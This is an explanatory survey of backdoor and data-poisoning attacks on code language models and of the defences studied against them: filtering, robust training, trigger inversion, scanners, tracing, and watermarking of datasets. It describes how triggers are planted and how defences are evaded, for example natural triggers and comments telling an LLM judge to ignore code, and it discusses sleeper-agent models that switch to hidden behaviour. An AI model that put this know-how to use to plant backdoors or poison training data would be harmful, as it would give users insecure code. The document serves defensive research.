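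KillBadCode's perfect detection rate is doubtful in at least one case. In the attacks on code repair, the payload was a fixed malicious program that a clean model never produced. One of these attacks used a trigger that rotated among five tokens. KillBadCode supposedly removed every example poisoned by this attack, but the retrained model still produced the malicious program for 15.18% of triggered inputs. Either some poisoned examples survived or one of the figures is wrong. The success rates of the other four attacks on code repair fell from about 100% to between 0% and 3.2%.

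The tool also depends on details that a developer might easily get wrong. When Sun and colleagues replaced the simple model with Code Llama, the tool flagged 92.87% of the clean examples in one test, up from 3.81%. They think that large models use the wider context to adjust to an odd token, while the simple one fails on anything unfamiliar. Using CodeBERT's tokenizer instead of Code Llama's cut the tool's average detection rate on the defect detection task from 100% to 8.37%.

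An attacker who knows about KillBadCode can pick a more natural trigger. In two such attacks, the tool still found averages of 96.48% and 94.93% of the poisoned examples, but the researchers don't report whether the remaining examples were enough to plant the backdoor. A common word such as "get", which occurs in 61.48% of the Python functions, keeps the code looking natural but makes a weak trigger, as it did for BADCODE.

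Adding up the reductions could miss the trigger when poison is rare. If the example dataset grew to a million files with only 20 triggers, the total for "_apple" would be 300. If "_levy" stayed as common as before, it would occur in 400 files and total 7,200. Enough harmless words like it would push the trigger out of the top ten. Sun and colleagues tested only poison rates from 1% to 50%. They also say the tool is not suited to triggers in comments.

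### The cost of false positives

Suppose a collection holds a million clean files and 20 poisoned ones. A filter that catches all 20 but wrongly flags 1% of the clean files discards 10,000 good files, or 500 for every poisoned one. KillBadCode's false-positive rate averages just under 7% across the 20 tests (although the abstract gives 8.30%), which would discard almost 70,000 good files. A rate of 30%, typical of activation clustering in these tests, would discard 300,000.

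Checking 10,000 files by hand at two minutes each would take more than 330 hours, so a developer would probably delete them unread. KillBadCode deletes every file that contains a flagged word, which could remove most of the examples of one library, whereas a random loss of 1% would hardly matter in a large corpus. It always picks ten words and so deletes files even from a dataset that nobody has poisoned, which makes a flagged file weak evidence of an attack.

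The paper overstates how reliable its flags are. For one attack on defect detection, it reports that 96.42% of the flagged examples were poisoned. With 1% of the data poisoned and 3.81% of the clean examples flagged, about 21% of the flagged examples would be poisoned. The published figure would be roughly right if half of the examples were poisoned.

Sun and colleagues suggest a second check to recover good examples that were wrongly flagged. The developer trains a model on the cleaned data and deletes a flagged example only if the model's answer differs from the one in the dataset. They report that this reduces false positives but takes longer. The check suits yes-or-no answers better than generated code, because two correct programs can differ.

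A backdoor attack can succeed more often after poor filtering than before it. Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Code Language Models against Backdoor Attacks with Deceptive Cross-Entropy Loss*, tested BKI, a method that deletes examples containing words with a suspiciously large influence on the model. BKI cut an attack's success rate on CodeBERT from 87.3% to 18.3% on one dataset, but the rate rose from 57.0% to 93.9% on another. The researchers attribute the rise to the loss of clean examples, which increases the share of poisoned ones. But the quality of the model's normal output also rose slightly, so the retrained model may instead have learned everything better, including the trigger.

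### Training that resists the poison

A developer can also leave the poisoned files in place and change how the model learns from them. Yang and colleagues observed that models learn common patterns first and backdoors later. In one experiment, the attack's success rate jumped to nearly 90% by the third pass through the data. Their defence, DeCE, reduces the influence of examples that conflict with what the model has already learned.

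Training works by reducing a number called the loss. For each token in a training file, the usual loss is −log p, where p is the probability that the model gave that token. DeCE replaces p with a blend:

p′ = αᵉp + (1 − αᵉ)y′

Here e is the pass number, α is a setting just below 1 (0.99 by default), and y′ is a slightly softened version of the correct answer, close to 1 for the token in the file. The loss becomes −log p′. Because p′ always includes part of the correct answer, even a token the model considered almost impossible no longer produces a huge loss.

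The paper explains the defence by the slope of the loss, which has no limit under the usual formula when p approaches zero. That is only part of the explanation, because models first calculate raw scores and then convert them into probabilities. Ignoring the softening, the pull of a training token on its own raw score is 1 − p with the usual loss. With DeCE, it is

αᵉp(1 − p) / (αᵉp + 1 − αᵉ)

On the tenth pass, a token with a probability of 0.001 has a pull of about 0.009 instead of 0.999. For a token with a probability of 0.5, the pull falls only from 0.50 to 0.41. The model therefore learns almost nothing from tokens to which it assigns a very low probability, which would include rare but legitimate code. The softening keeps training from stalling altogether, and when the researchers switched it off, the model's output became useless.

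DeCE was tested on models that write or repair code, with triggers that included nonsense tags, dead code and AFRAIDOOR's adapted names. On five models of up to 350 million parameters, it lowered the attacks' success rate to 0.05% or less in every test. The models' normal output mostly stayed about as good, although CodeT5 lost more than six points on one measure of similarity to the reference answers.

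Another test used a larger dataset and the HumanEval programming tasks. The paper gives the poison rate for this test as 5% in one place and 10% in another.

| Model | Tasks solved: clean / poisoned / with DeCE | Attack success: poisoned / with DeCE |
|---|---|---|
| CodeT5+ 220M | 13.4% / 11.6% / 14.0% | 75.6% / 1.2% |
| CodeGen 350M | 18.9% / 18.3% / 19.5% | 98.8% / 2.4% |
| Code Llama 7B | 32.9% / 26.8% / 31.7% | 63.4% / 1.2% |

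These are the best results of any defence discussed here for models that write code, but the payloads may have made the task easier. Two of them were a database query with a condition that is always true and an infinite loop, which a clean model would rarely write. In one of Schuster and colleagues' case studies, by contrast, GPT-2 gave ECB a probability of 3.8% before the attack. On the tenth pass, DeCE would reduce the pull of such a token from 0.96 to about 0.25, which might not be enough to keep the model from learning it, though the DeCE study did not test this.

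### Comparing the tests

Yang and colleagues tested their defence, DeCE, at the highest poison rates they had tried, 5% for writing code from a description and 1% for code repair. An outsider who plants files in a public collection would rarely reach either rate. DeCE doesn't have to find the poisoned examples, so it may work better than a filter when they are rare, but that needs testing. Yang and colleagues discuss an attacker who knows about DeCE and plants more poison in response, but they did not try such an attack. Sun and colleagues did test two attacks designed to evade their filter, so their evidence is stronger here.

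Attack success rates for classifiers need a different baseline from those for models that write code, because a classifier can give the attacker's preferred verdict by mistake. A defect detector trained on clean data did so for 31% of triggered inputs, so KillBadCode's reduction of the attack success rate from 99% to 34% is almost a complete success. DeCE's result on a classifier of badly designed code is harder to believe. The classifier was right only about 85% of the time, yet its attack success rate was exactly zero, which means none of its mistakes favoured the attacker.

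KillBadCode was tested on four tasks, none of which involved writing code from a request, and only against triggers that were odd names or dead code. Attacks on code-writing models have also used formatting as a trigger, which adds no unusual word, or insecure answers with no trigger. If poisoned files differ from secure ones only in using ECB encryption mode instead of CBC, KillBadCode has little to detect, because ECB also appears in clean code.

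## Finding a backdoor in a finished model and tracing its source

A company that has only the finished model can't clean the training data, but it can run the model as often as it likes and search for inputs that make it misbehave.

### Working backwards to the trigger

Trigger inversion starts from an output the attacker might want and searches for a piece of text that produces it. For a defect detector, the defender has only two outputs to try. For each output y, the defender looks for the text t that minimises

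L(t, y) = the average of ℓ(f(s ⊕ t), y) over clean samples s

Here s ⊕ t is a sample with the text inserted, f is the model, and ℓ measures how far the model's answer is from y. If one short name makes the model pass nearly every flawed function, and no name works as well in the other direction, the model probably has a backdoor.

*Eliminating Backdoors in Neural Code Models for Secure Code Understanding* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adapted this search to code. Its tool, EliBadCode, needs the model's weights and about 30 clean samples per output. With fewer than 20, it did not find the trigger.

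CodeBERT has a vocabulary of 50,265 tokens, which allows about 3 × 10²³ five-token triggers. EliBadCode first discards every token that can't be part of a variable or function name. For Java this leaves 15,838 tokens and about 10²¹ triggers, which is still far too many to try. So the tool starts with random tokens and uses the model's gradients to estimate which replacements would lower the loss. It tests 64 altered versions, keeps the best and repeats this 100 times, so it tries only about 6,400 triggers for each output.

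The search can also find an adversarial example, which would fool a clean model too. Sun and colleagues noticed that a planted trigger works in any name in the function, while an adversarial example works only in certain names. EliBadCode therefore puts its candidate triggers where a change normally affects the model's answer least. In one test, this cut the number of rounds needed from 52 to 25.

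In a test on 18 backdoored and six clean models, the tool had no false positives, whereas an older inversion method had a false-positive rate of 50%. With only six clean models, though, the tool's true false-positive rate could still be almost 40%. The tool also handles only triggers hidden in names, and it works only on models that classify or search code, because a model that writes code has no short list of outputs to work backwards from.

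### Lessons from the TrojAI programme

The US programme TrojAI, started in 2020, ran rounds of competition between research teams building backdoor detectors. According to Reese and colleagues, trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach, especially as models grew, but it required a lot of computation. The main alternative was weight analysis, which looks for statistical anomalies in the weights without running the model. It was fast and worked best on small models when teams had other models for comparison. In large models, the traces of a backdoor became too faint to detect this way.

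Detection techniques that worked on image models also often failed on language models, and the teams had to do significant work to adapt them. Reese and colleagues conclude that large language models have too many possible inputs for traditional detection to be computationally feasible.

A recent weight-analysis result is more encouraging, but only for small models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* describes a statistic, calculated from the weights alone, that ranks every token in the vocabulary as a possible part of the trigger. In all 14 ordinary backdoors, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger. The method still worked on 12 of 14 backdoors when the attacker had not changed the layers it examines, and on 10 of 12 when the attacker had retrained those layers on clean data to hide the traces. Both test models have fewer than 400 million parameters, a size at which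 TrojAI's teams also did well.

### Getting a model to repeat its poisoned examples

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, avoid searching the whole vocabulary. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the researchers, all at Microsoft, found that backdoored models reproduce their poisoned examples more accurately than their clean ones. Their scanner uses this to collect candidate triggers:

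- It gives the model only the markers that normally come just before a user's message, and lets it continue the text under 510 different sampling settings.
- It groups similar outputs and extracts the pieces of text that recur in at least a third of the largest group.
- It cuts these pieces into candidates of two, five or ten tokens and puts each one in front of ordinary prompts to see how the model reacts.

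A trigger leaves three signs. The output differs from what the model would otherwise write, and it becomes more predictable. The remaining sign is in the attention layers, where the tokens of the prompt take little account of the trigger. The scanner measures this with

L_attn = β · (1 / ((N − X)X)) · Σᵢ Σⱼ Āᵢⱼ

The candidate occupies positions 1 to X, and the prompt occupies positions X + 1 to N. Āᵢⱼ is the average attention from prompt token i to candidate token j, and β is a weighting factor. A low score suggests that the candidate is a trigger. A harmless string that the model ignores might also score low, so the scanner combines all three signs.

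The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to activate the backdoor. In the smallest model tested, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted ones could also activate a backdoor. But attackers can train a backdoor to require the exact trigger. One test case in *From Poisoned to Aware* (2025) was trained to respond only to four particular words in the right order.

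AI News reports that the scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, though with so few models the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%. The scanner also reconstructed working triggers for most of the models trained to write vulnerable code. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that this case is harder, because the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response. Insecure code differs from one request to the next, so the trigger makes the output only slightly more predictable, and the attention pattern is also weaker.

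The method may fail altogether if the trigger is not a fixed string. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether letting a model write freely would reveal a backdoor triggered by obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 outputs was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. The test did not run Microsoft's full scanner, but it suggests that triggers such as a formatting style or a certain kind of function would be equally hard to recover from a model's free output.

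Other researchers have tried to recover triggers that depend on a prompt's meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Qin, Hua and colleagues succeeded with simple backdoors when they already knew what the backdoor did, but their methods failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger. Its test cases include a backdoor that makes a model write insecure code.

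### Checking each input

A company can also check the model's inputs instead of the model itself. Suppose a defect detector passes a defective file because it contains a hidden trigger. The company can delete one line at a time and rerun the detector. Most deletions won't change the verdict, but deleting the line with the trigger will switch it to "defective", which makes that line suspect. OSEQL and CodePurify use this approach for code models, removing or masking parts of the input and checking how the output changes.

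The approach needs no training data, but checking a 200-line file by removing one line at a time takes 200 extra runs. It can also make the model less accurate on ordinary code. Sun and colleagues tested AttDef, a defence from natural-language processing that masks suspicious words. On a CodeT5 defect detector, it lowered an attack's success rate from 98.64% to 18.64%, but accuracy fell from 64.06% to 56.37%, not far above the 50% expected from random guessing. On clone detection, the same attack still succeeded more than 60% of the time.

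Sun and colleagues point out that these checks leave the backdoor in the model and can't detect it until a triggered input arrives. The checks are also harder to apply to a model that writes code, since deleting a line from the prompt often changes the completion for reasons unrelated to a backdoor. If the trigger is the formatting of the whole file, deleting any one line doesn't remove it.

A check can instead monitor the model's internal activity. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes simple classifiers that detected when a sleeper-agent model was about to switch to its hidden behaviour. They reportedly ranked a triggered case above a normal one more than 99% of the time. The classifiers worked even when their training examples did not include the trigger, but they might not work on a different family of models or on a backdoor trained to evade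 them.

### Removing the backdoor

Fine-tuning a model on clean code often fails to remove a backdoor because the trigger never appears during training, which is also why the safety training in *Sleeper Agents* failed. EliBadCode therefore adds its reconstructed trigger to a fifth of the clean samples and trains the model to stop giving the attacker's answer, a process called unlearning. It updates only the last layer, to preserve the model's normal abilities.

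Sun and colleagues tested unlearning on CodeBERT, CodeT5 and UniXcoder, with 2% of the training data poisoned. The table gives the average attack success rate across the three models. Ordinary fine-tuning used the same amount of clean data as unlearning, and the researchers did not report fine-tuning results for AFRAIDOOR.

| Attack | Defect detection: before / ordinary fine-tuning / unlearning | Clone detection: before / ordinary fine-tuning / unlearning |
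|---|---|---|
| CodePoisoner | 99.0% / 94.6% / 0.9% | 100% / 97.0% / 4.7% |
| BADCODE | 99.8% / 96.8% / 2.6% | 100% / 97.1% / 6.1% |
| AFRAIDOOR | 95.9% / – / 10.3% | 94.4% / – / 15.1% |

Unlearning works against backdoors where ordinary fine-tuning doesn't, even with an imperfect trigger. In one case, the reconstructed trigger was six character edits away from the real ten-character trigger. Unlearning helped less in code search. The backdoor had raised snippets from halfway down the results to about the 10% mark, and unlearning moved them back only to about 25%.

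The lowest rates for defect detection are suspiciously good, since a clean detector in the KillBadCode study mistakenly passed 31% of triggered inputs. A rate of 0.9% suggests that the repaired model has learned to treat the trigger as a sign of a defect, which would stop the attack but could cause false alarms on harmless code with a similar name. According to the abstract, accuracy on defect detection fell by 0.01% on average after the BADCODE attack, but the paper's results show a drop of about 1.2 percentage points.

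The researchers measured success with the attacker's real trigger, which a company would not have. The company could test the repaired model only with the trigger it had reconstructed, so it would not notice a second backdoor in the model. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem because defenders can't be certain that nothing remains.

Switching off the part of a model that recognises the trigger may not disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switch from English to French or German when a prompt contains a trigger. Some internal features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing other features stopped it. *Compositional Threat Analysis* reports that targeted latent adversarial training made backdoor removal more effective without knowledge of the trigger.

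### From a bad completion to the poisoned files

If a user reports an insecure suggestion, a developer who still has the training data can use that one example to see what the payload looks like and search for the training files that caused it. Gao and colleagues built CodeTracer for this situation. It uses the fine-tuning data, the reported prompt and the model's completion, and works in three steps.

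First, a language model (GPT-4.1 by default) reads the prompt and the completion and writes a structured description of the unsafe logic. The description covers the type of weakness, why it is dangerous, how an attacker might disguise it, and the insecure snippet itself. Variable names and other surface details don't matter.

Next, the tool searches the training data for similar code. UniXcoder turns the insecure snippet ĉ into a vector, and does the same for every function in a training file d. If the file's functions are d₁ to dₙ, its score is

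H(ĉ, d) = max over i of sim(f(ĉ), f(dᵢ))

where f(·) is the vector and sim is cosine similarity. Taking the maximum means that a long file with one bad function scores as high as that function would alone. An average would let harmless code hide it. The tool keeps the 500 files with the highest scores.

Finally, GPT-4.1 compares each of the 500 files with the description and decides whether it contains the same unsafe behaviour.

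The researchers fine-tuned CodeGen models on 80,000 clean Python files and 20 poisoned ones. For TROJANPUZZLE, which needs several variants of each file, they used 140 poisoned files. They tested eight attacks, including those that evade scanners, and three weaknesses. The table gives the range across the eight attacks.

| Weakness | Poisoned files missed | Clean files flagged, out of 80,000 | Attack success before / after removing the flagged files |
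|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe page template | 0–3% | 26–52 | 17–72% / 0–2% |
| Certificate check switched off | 0–2% | 25–72 | 23–89% / 0–3% |
| Network service open to every address | 0–2% | 28–69 | 23–85% / 0–2% |

Tracing one completion took 47 seconds and cost $0.33, or less than a tenth of a cent per file judged. Longer files would probably cost more.

The developer has to find nearly all the poisoned files, because those left behind can keep the attack working. In one test, a rival method found 83% of them, but removing those only cut the attack's success rate from 65% of prompts to 20%. Removing files also doesn't repair a model that has already learned from them, so the developer has to fine-tune again from a clean base model.

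The paper rounds the false-positive rate to 0.00, which makes the tool look more precise than it is. The tool can't flag more than 500 files, so the rate could not exceed about 0.6%. In the tests with 20 poisoned files, it flagged more clean files than poisoned ones, including 5% to 15% of the clean files it assessed. The number of flagged files is still manageable. Reading 45 to 92 of them at two minutes each would take about 1.5 to 3 hours, whereas KillBadCode's average rate would flag about 5,600.

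The limit of 500 candidates also restricts how large an attack the tool can trace from one report. Gao and colleagues say the tool stayed accurate as they added more poison, up to 320 files for most attacks and 2,240 for TROJANPUZZLE. Since 500 candidates can't include 2,240 poisoned files, the TROJANPUZZLE result must depend on a larger limit or on several reports.

Gao and colleagues also tested two attacks designed to defeat the tool. The miss rate rose to 5% when the malicious function was padded with unrelated code, and to 2% when comments told the language model to ignore the code. When they enlarged the clean dataset to eight million files, the tool still missed at most 2% of the poisoned files.

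Help Net Security's *A forensic tool for backdoored code completions in AI assistants* points out that all three weaknesses are common in innocent code, so the low number of false positives means little unless the clean files included enough examples of them. The tool checks whether a file contains the same unsafe behaviour, not whether somebody planted it, so a programmer who switched off a certificate check while testing could end up on the list of suspects. The article also notes that some of the rival methods come from the same group's earlier work, and that GPT-4.1 both writes the description and judges the files, although Gao and colleagues got similar miss rates on the template weakness with five other language models.

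CodeTracer also depends on an honest report. Someone could invent a bad completion to cast suspicion on another person's files, so Gao and colleagues suggest that a human review reports first. The developer could also rerun the reported prompt to see whether the model produces that code. The method assumes a clean base model, so it can't trace poison from pre-training.

### What a team can check today

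A team that has downloaded a model should scan the files for malware before loading them. Microsoft warns that an attacker can put ordinary malicious code in a model file, and that this code runs as soon as somebody opens the file. A malware scan can't detect a backdoor in the weights. For that, the team could try a trigger scanner, which is most likely to find a trigger that is a fixed string. The scanner needs the weights, so a team that uses a model through a company's online service can't run it.

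Either team can run prompts that involve a security decision, with and without the cues an attacker would most likely use to target that team, such as its licence notice, imports, developers' names and formatting. It should run each prompt several times, since completions vary by chance, and run the same prompts on another developer's model for comparison. If insecure completions appear mainly when one of these cues is present, the team should stop using the model until it can explain why.

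Reese and colleagues recommend combining such tests with checks on a model's origin, filters on its inputs and outputs, and continuous monitoring. If the model runs as an agent, the team also needs the sandboxes and narrow permissions that Microsoft advises.

The team should also save the full prompt with every insecure completion it finds, including any text its tools added. The trigger may be in that added text, and without the full prompt the supplier may be unable to reproduce the fault or trace it to a training file.

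## Backdoors as watermarks against unauthorised training

The owner of a code collection can also use a backdoor to help prove that someone trained a model on the collection without permission, though it can't prevent the training. Researchers call this dataset watermarking. The owner plants a harmless trigger and response in the collection before releasing it. A company that trains on the collection without permission usually keeps its training data secret, so the owner can only send the suspect model prompts and study the answers. If the model gives the response much more often when the trigger is present, it probably learned the link from the collection.

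### Adding marked files to a repository

Sun, Du and colleagues (2021), in *CoProtector*, proposed a tool for open-source developers after GitHub trained its Copilot assistant on public code regardless of licence. The tool adds files of altered functions to a repository. Each function has an odd word in its comment and two odd words or statements in its code. A code-completion model learns to follow the first odd word or statement in the code with the second. A model that writes code from a description learns to respond to the odd word in the comment, so the same files work against several kinds of model.

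CoProtector can also damage a model. It replaces names with random words, swaps in statements from other functions, or reverses a comment's meaning, for example by changing "save" to "delete". Its tests covered models that write, search and summarise code, and used 394,471 Java functions. Adding about 39,000 damaged functions, equal to 10% of the dataset, lowered search quality by between 1.1% and 7.3%, depending on the method. The deterrent therefore needs many developers to take part.

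The test detected every watermark within 500 queries when only 0.1% of the functions, or about 390, were watermarked. Watermarking a much larger share could work worse. At 50% and above, GPT-2 began to give the watermark response without the trigger, so the triggered prompts no longer stood out.

### Rewriting code into equivalent forms

Sun, Song and colleagues (2023), in *CodeMark*, add no files. They rewrite existing lines using edits like those that serve as triggers in attacks, which are meant to leave the program's behaviour unchanged. Python has two ways to create an empty list, for example, and two ways to count up from zero:

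```python
items = []
items = list()

steps = range(n)
steps = range(0, n)
```

Wherever a function creates an empty list and later counts from zero, CodeMark uses the less common form of both: `list()` instead of `[]`, and `range(0, n)` instead of `range(n)`. A model trained on the resulting code becomes more likely to write `range(0, n)` after `list()`.

Some of CodeMark's other pairs are not strictly equivalent. One makes Python display printed text immediately, which can slow down a program that prints a lot. Another makes Java create a new copy of a string, which can change the result when a program checks whether two strings are the same object.

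### Testing a suspect model

The owner keeps the marked functions and cuts each one off just before the response to make the triggered prompts. The control prompts are the same, but with the trigger in its usual form.

Suppose the model gives the marked response to 30 of 100 triggered prompts and 5 of 100 controls. If the trigger made no difference, the best estimate of the common rate would be 35 in 200, or 17.5%. The test divides the observed difference by the typical size of a chance difference:

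z = (0.30 − 0.05) / √(0.175 × 0.825 × (1/100 + 1/100)) ≈ 4.7

Chance would produce a gap this large about three times in a million. With only 20 prompts of each kind, the same rates would give six responses versus one, and chance would produce at least that gap about 9% of the time.

CoProtector and CodeMark use a t-test, which compares averages and assumes roughly bell-shaped data. *PuzzleMark* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead uses Fisher's exact test, which is designed for yes-or-no results and calculates the probability directly. The choice hardly matters with hundreds of prompts and a large difference, but it can matter when marked responses are rare.

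The CodeMark team trained GPT-2 and CodeT5 on 412,178 Python functions or 454,451 Java functions. Each of the team's four watermarks appeared in 0.4% to 2.7% of the functions. With up to 1,000 prompts, the test detected a watermark in every watermarked model and in none of the others. On one measure, the similarity between the models' code and the reference code fell by an average of 0.6%.

Twenty-two programmers also looked for suspicious code. Once they knew how both methods worked, they flagged 71% of CoProtector's samples, 16% of CodeMark's and 11% of the unmarked ones. But how easily people notice CodeMark's marks depends on the expressions it uses. In a smaller study by Huang and colleagues, participants flagged the list-and-range mark 18% of the time and a mark that called a function in an unusual way 68% of the time.

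### Finding and deleting the marks

Activation clustering found at most 56% of the functions CodeMark had watermarked, and spectral signatures found at most 5%. The owner's test still detected the watermark in models trained on the data left after filtering.

*DeCoMa* (Xiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) searches the code itself for pairs of patterns that occur together too often. It replaces details such as variable names with placeholders, so that the same construction counts as one pattern wherever it appears. It then counts how often each pair of patterns appears in the same function and flags pairs whose counts are far above average. It uses about 2,000 functions known to be clean to exclude pairs that are common anyway, then deletes every function that contains a flagged pair.

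DeCoMa found every marked function in its main tests, but it also discarded about 37% of the clean ones. The paper calls this rate low, and models trained on the remaining data performed about as well as before. DeCoMa also discards a third or more of an unmarked dataset, so its flags don't prove that a watermark exists. It caught all the examples poisoned by BADCODE and AFRAIDOOR too, so it could be a defence for developers who can accept losing a third of their data.

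Rewriting the code with a language model can also remove the watermark. GPT-4 removed the marks from 90% to 100% of samples, at about 36 seconds each. Xiao and colleagues consider this impractical for a whole dataset. Rewriting 412,178 functions one at a time would take about 170 days, but a company can run many requests at once. Some developers already rewrite code to make synthetic training data, and they could erase a watermark without knowing it was there.

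### Marks without a fixed pair

PuzzleMark responds to DeCoMa by teaching the model a rule instead of a fixed pair. If a function contains the variables `key` and `iterator`, for example, the tool renames a third variable `key_iterator`. The joined name differs from function to function, so no pair becomes unusually common. To test a model, the owner replaces `iterator` with a meaningless name and checks whether the model joins that name to `key`. An unmarked model would be unlikely to do so.

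The table gives the share of marked Python functions, then of unmarked ones, that each filter flagged in Huang and colleagues' tests.

| Watermark | DeCoMa: marked / unmarked | KillBadCode: marked / unmarked |
|---|---|---|
| CoProtector | 100% / 39% | 100% / 27% |
| CodeMark | 99% / 38% | 66% / 40% |
| PuzzleMark | 30% / 39% | 30% / 42% |

Both filters flagged PuzzleMark's functions less often than unmarked code, partly because the researchers avoided complex functions after finding that these two filters tend to flag them. The result doesn't show how PuzzleMark would perform against a filter it was not designed to evade. An attacker who guessed the fixed word `key` could find the marked functions with a text search. A second version prevents this by taking its first word from each function, but this makes the rule harder to learn.

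*DuCodeMark* (Chen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) links a naming style to an unusual pair of line breaks in printed text. It also adds poisoned examples that harm the model if someone removes the marks. Among functions that return a certain type of number, it marks half and poisons the other half so that they always return −1. The model doesn't learn the fault while both halves are present, but if someone deletes the marked half, only poisoned examples of that type remain. In the researchers' tests, this deletion lowered the share of programming tasks that models solved by 28.6%, whereas the watermark alone lowered it by 0.6%.

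Dataset owners can watermark ordinary text in a related way. *Leave No TRACE* (2025) describes a method in which the owner releases a version of the text rewritten with a secret key, then queries a suspect model to see whether someone fine-tuned it on that version.

### One repository in a large corpus

Mixing a marked dataset with other code weakens the watermark. When Sun and colleagues kept only a tenth of CodeMark's marks, the test still detected the watermark in six of eight cases on GPT-2 but in only two of eight on CodeT5. They nevertheless conclude that CodeMark resists dilution at this level. They argue that a thief would struggle to find enough comparable code to dilute the marks this far, which would take nine times as much code as the marked dataset contains. This argument is plausible for a thief who wants a specialised collection, but not for a company that adds the marked dataset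 to a corpus of trillions of tokens.

PuzzleMark did better, working in five of six tests on a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with marks in 0.1% of the functions. The researchers also marked single projects within the Python dataset. All three versions of the mark worked for pandas, which had about 1,000 suitable functions, and Spark, which had about 400. For osmnx, which had about 100, only one version passed (p = 0.029), and that result would not be significant after correcting for testing three versions.

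The 1,000 pandas functions were 0.24% of that dataset, but they would be 0.0001% of a billion functions. As with attacks, the share probably matters more when the trigger also occurs in clean code, as `list()` and a variable called `key` do. CoProtector's unusual words rarely occur in clean code and should survive dilution better, but they are the easiest to find. Deduplication could also replace a marked file with the unmarked original if both are public.

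Dilution also increases the number of queries an owner needs. If the marked response appeared for 6% of triggered prompts and 5% of controls, the owner would need about 8,000 prompts of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A provider might block that many automated requests.

The published tests sent code directly to small models, the largest of which had 3 billion parameters. A commercial assistant adds its own instructions to the prompt and may tidy up the answer. A tool that changed `list()` back to `[]` in the prompt would remove the trigger.

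### Accusing the wrong company

All four watermarking studies treat a p-value below 0.05 as a positive result. A test with that threshold can wrongly flag up to one in twenty models that were not trained on the watermarked code. The risk grows if the owner tests several marks and needs only one to pass, as CodeMark allows. With four independent marks, it could reach 19%.

Huang and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 0%, based on 18 tests of unmarked models. Even if the true rate were 5%, 18 independent tests would have a 40% chance of producing no false alarms. A threshold of one in a million would be much safer, and 13 of CodeMark's 16 positive results and all 18 of PuzzleMark's in these experiments would still have met it.

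A tiny p-value is strong evidence against chance but does not rule out other explanations. Programmers who write `list()` may also tend to write `range(0, n)`, and a model could learn this habit from unmarked code. The owner should therefore run the same test on models that cannot have seen the collection. A company may also have trained on a copy that somebody else published, or on code that another marked model wrote. Xiao and colleagues point out that an attacker who discovers a watermark could plant it in other datasets, which would make innocent developers' models test positive.

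In a dispute, the owner would also have to show that they chose the mark before testing the model. Otherwise, they could have tried thousands of trigger-output pairs and reported the one that fitted. The owner could show this by depositing a sealed description of the mark with a third party before releasing the data.

### Harm to people who did nothing wrong

CoProtector's damaging files could harm developers who never meant to break a rule, so the tool adds a notice for crawlers and a warning for human readers. Sun and colleagues write that without such notices, the protected repositories would become "an immoral malicious attack on all the code models". Developers can also post the notice without adding any poison, which may deter cautious crawler operators at no risk to anyone.

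A notice protects only those who see it. If somebody copies individual files into another project or dataset without the notice, the next developer has no warning. The people who use the resulting model would get worse code, even though they had no say in its training.

DuCodeMark's hidden penalty is harder to justify than poison declared in a notice. A licensed user who runs a filter such as DeCoMa to protect a model from real attacks might delete the marked functions and so activate the poison. The poisoned functions are also incorrect, so a programmer who copies one gets a function that always returns −1. A watermark that only chooses between equivalent expressions avoids both problems and can still provide evidence against a company that trained on the collection without permission.
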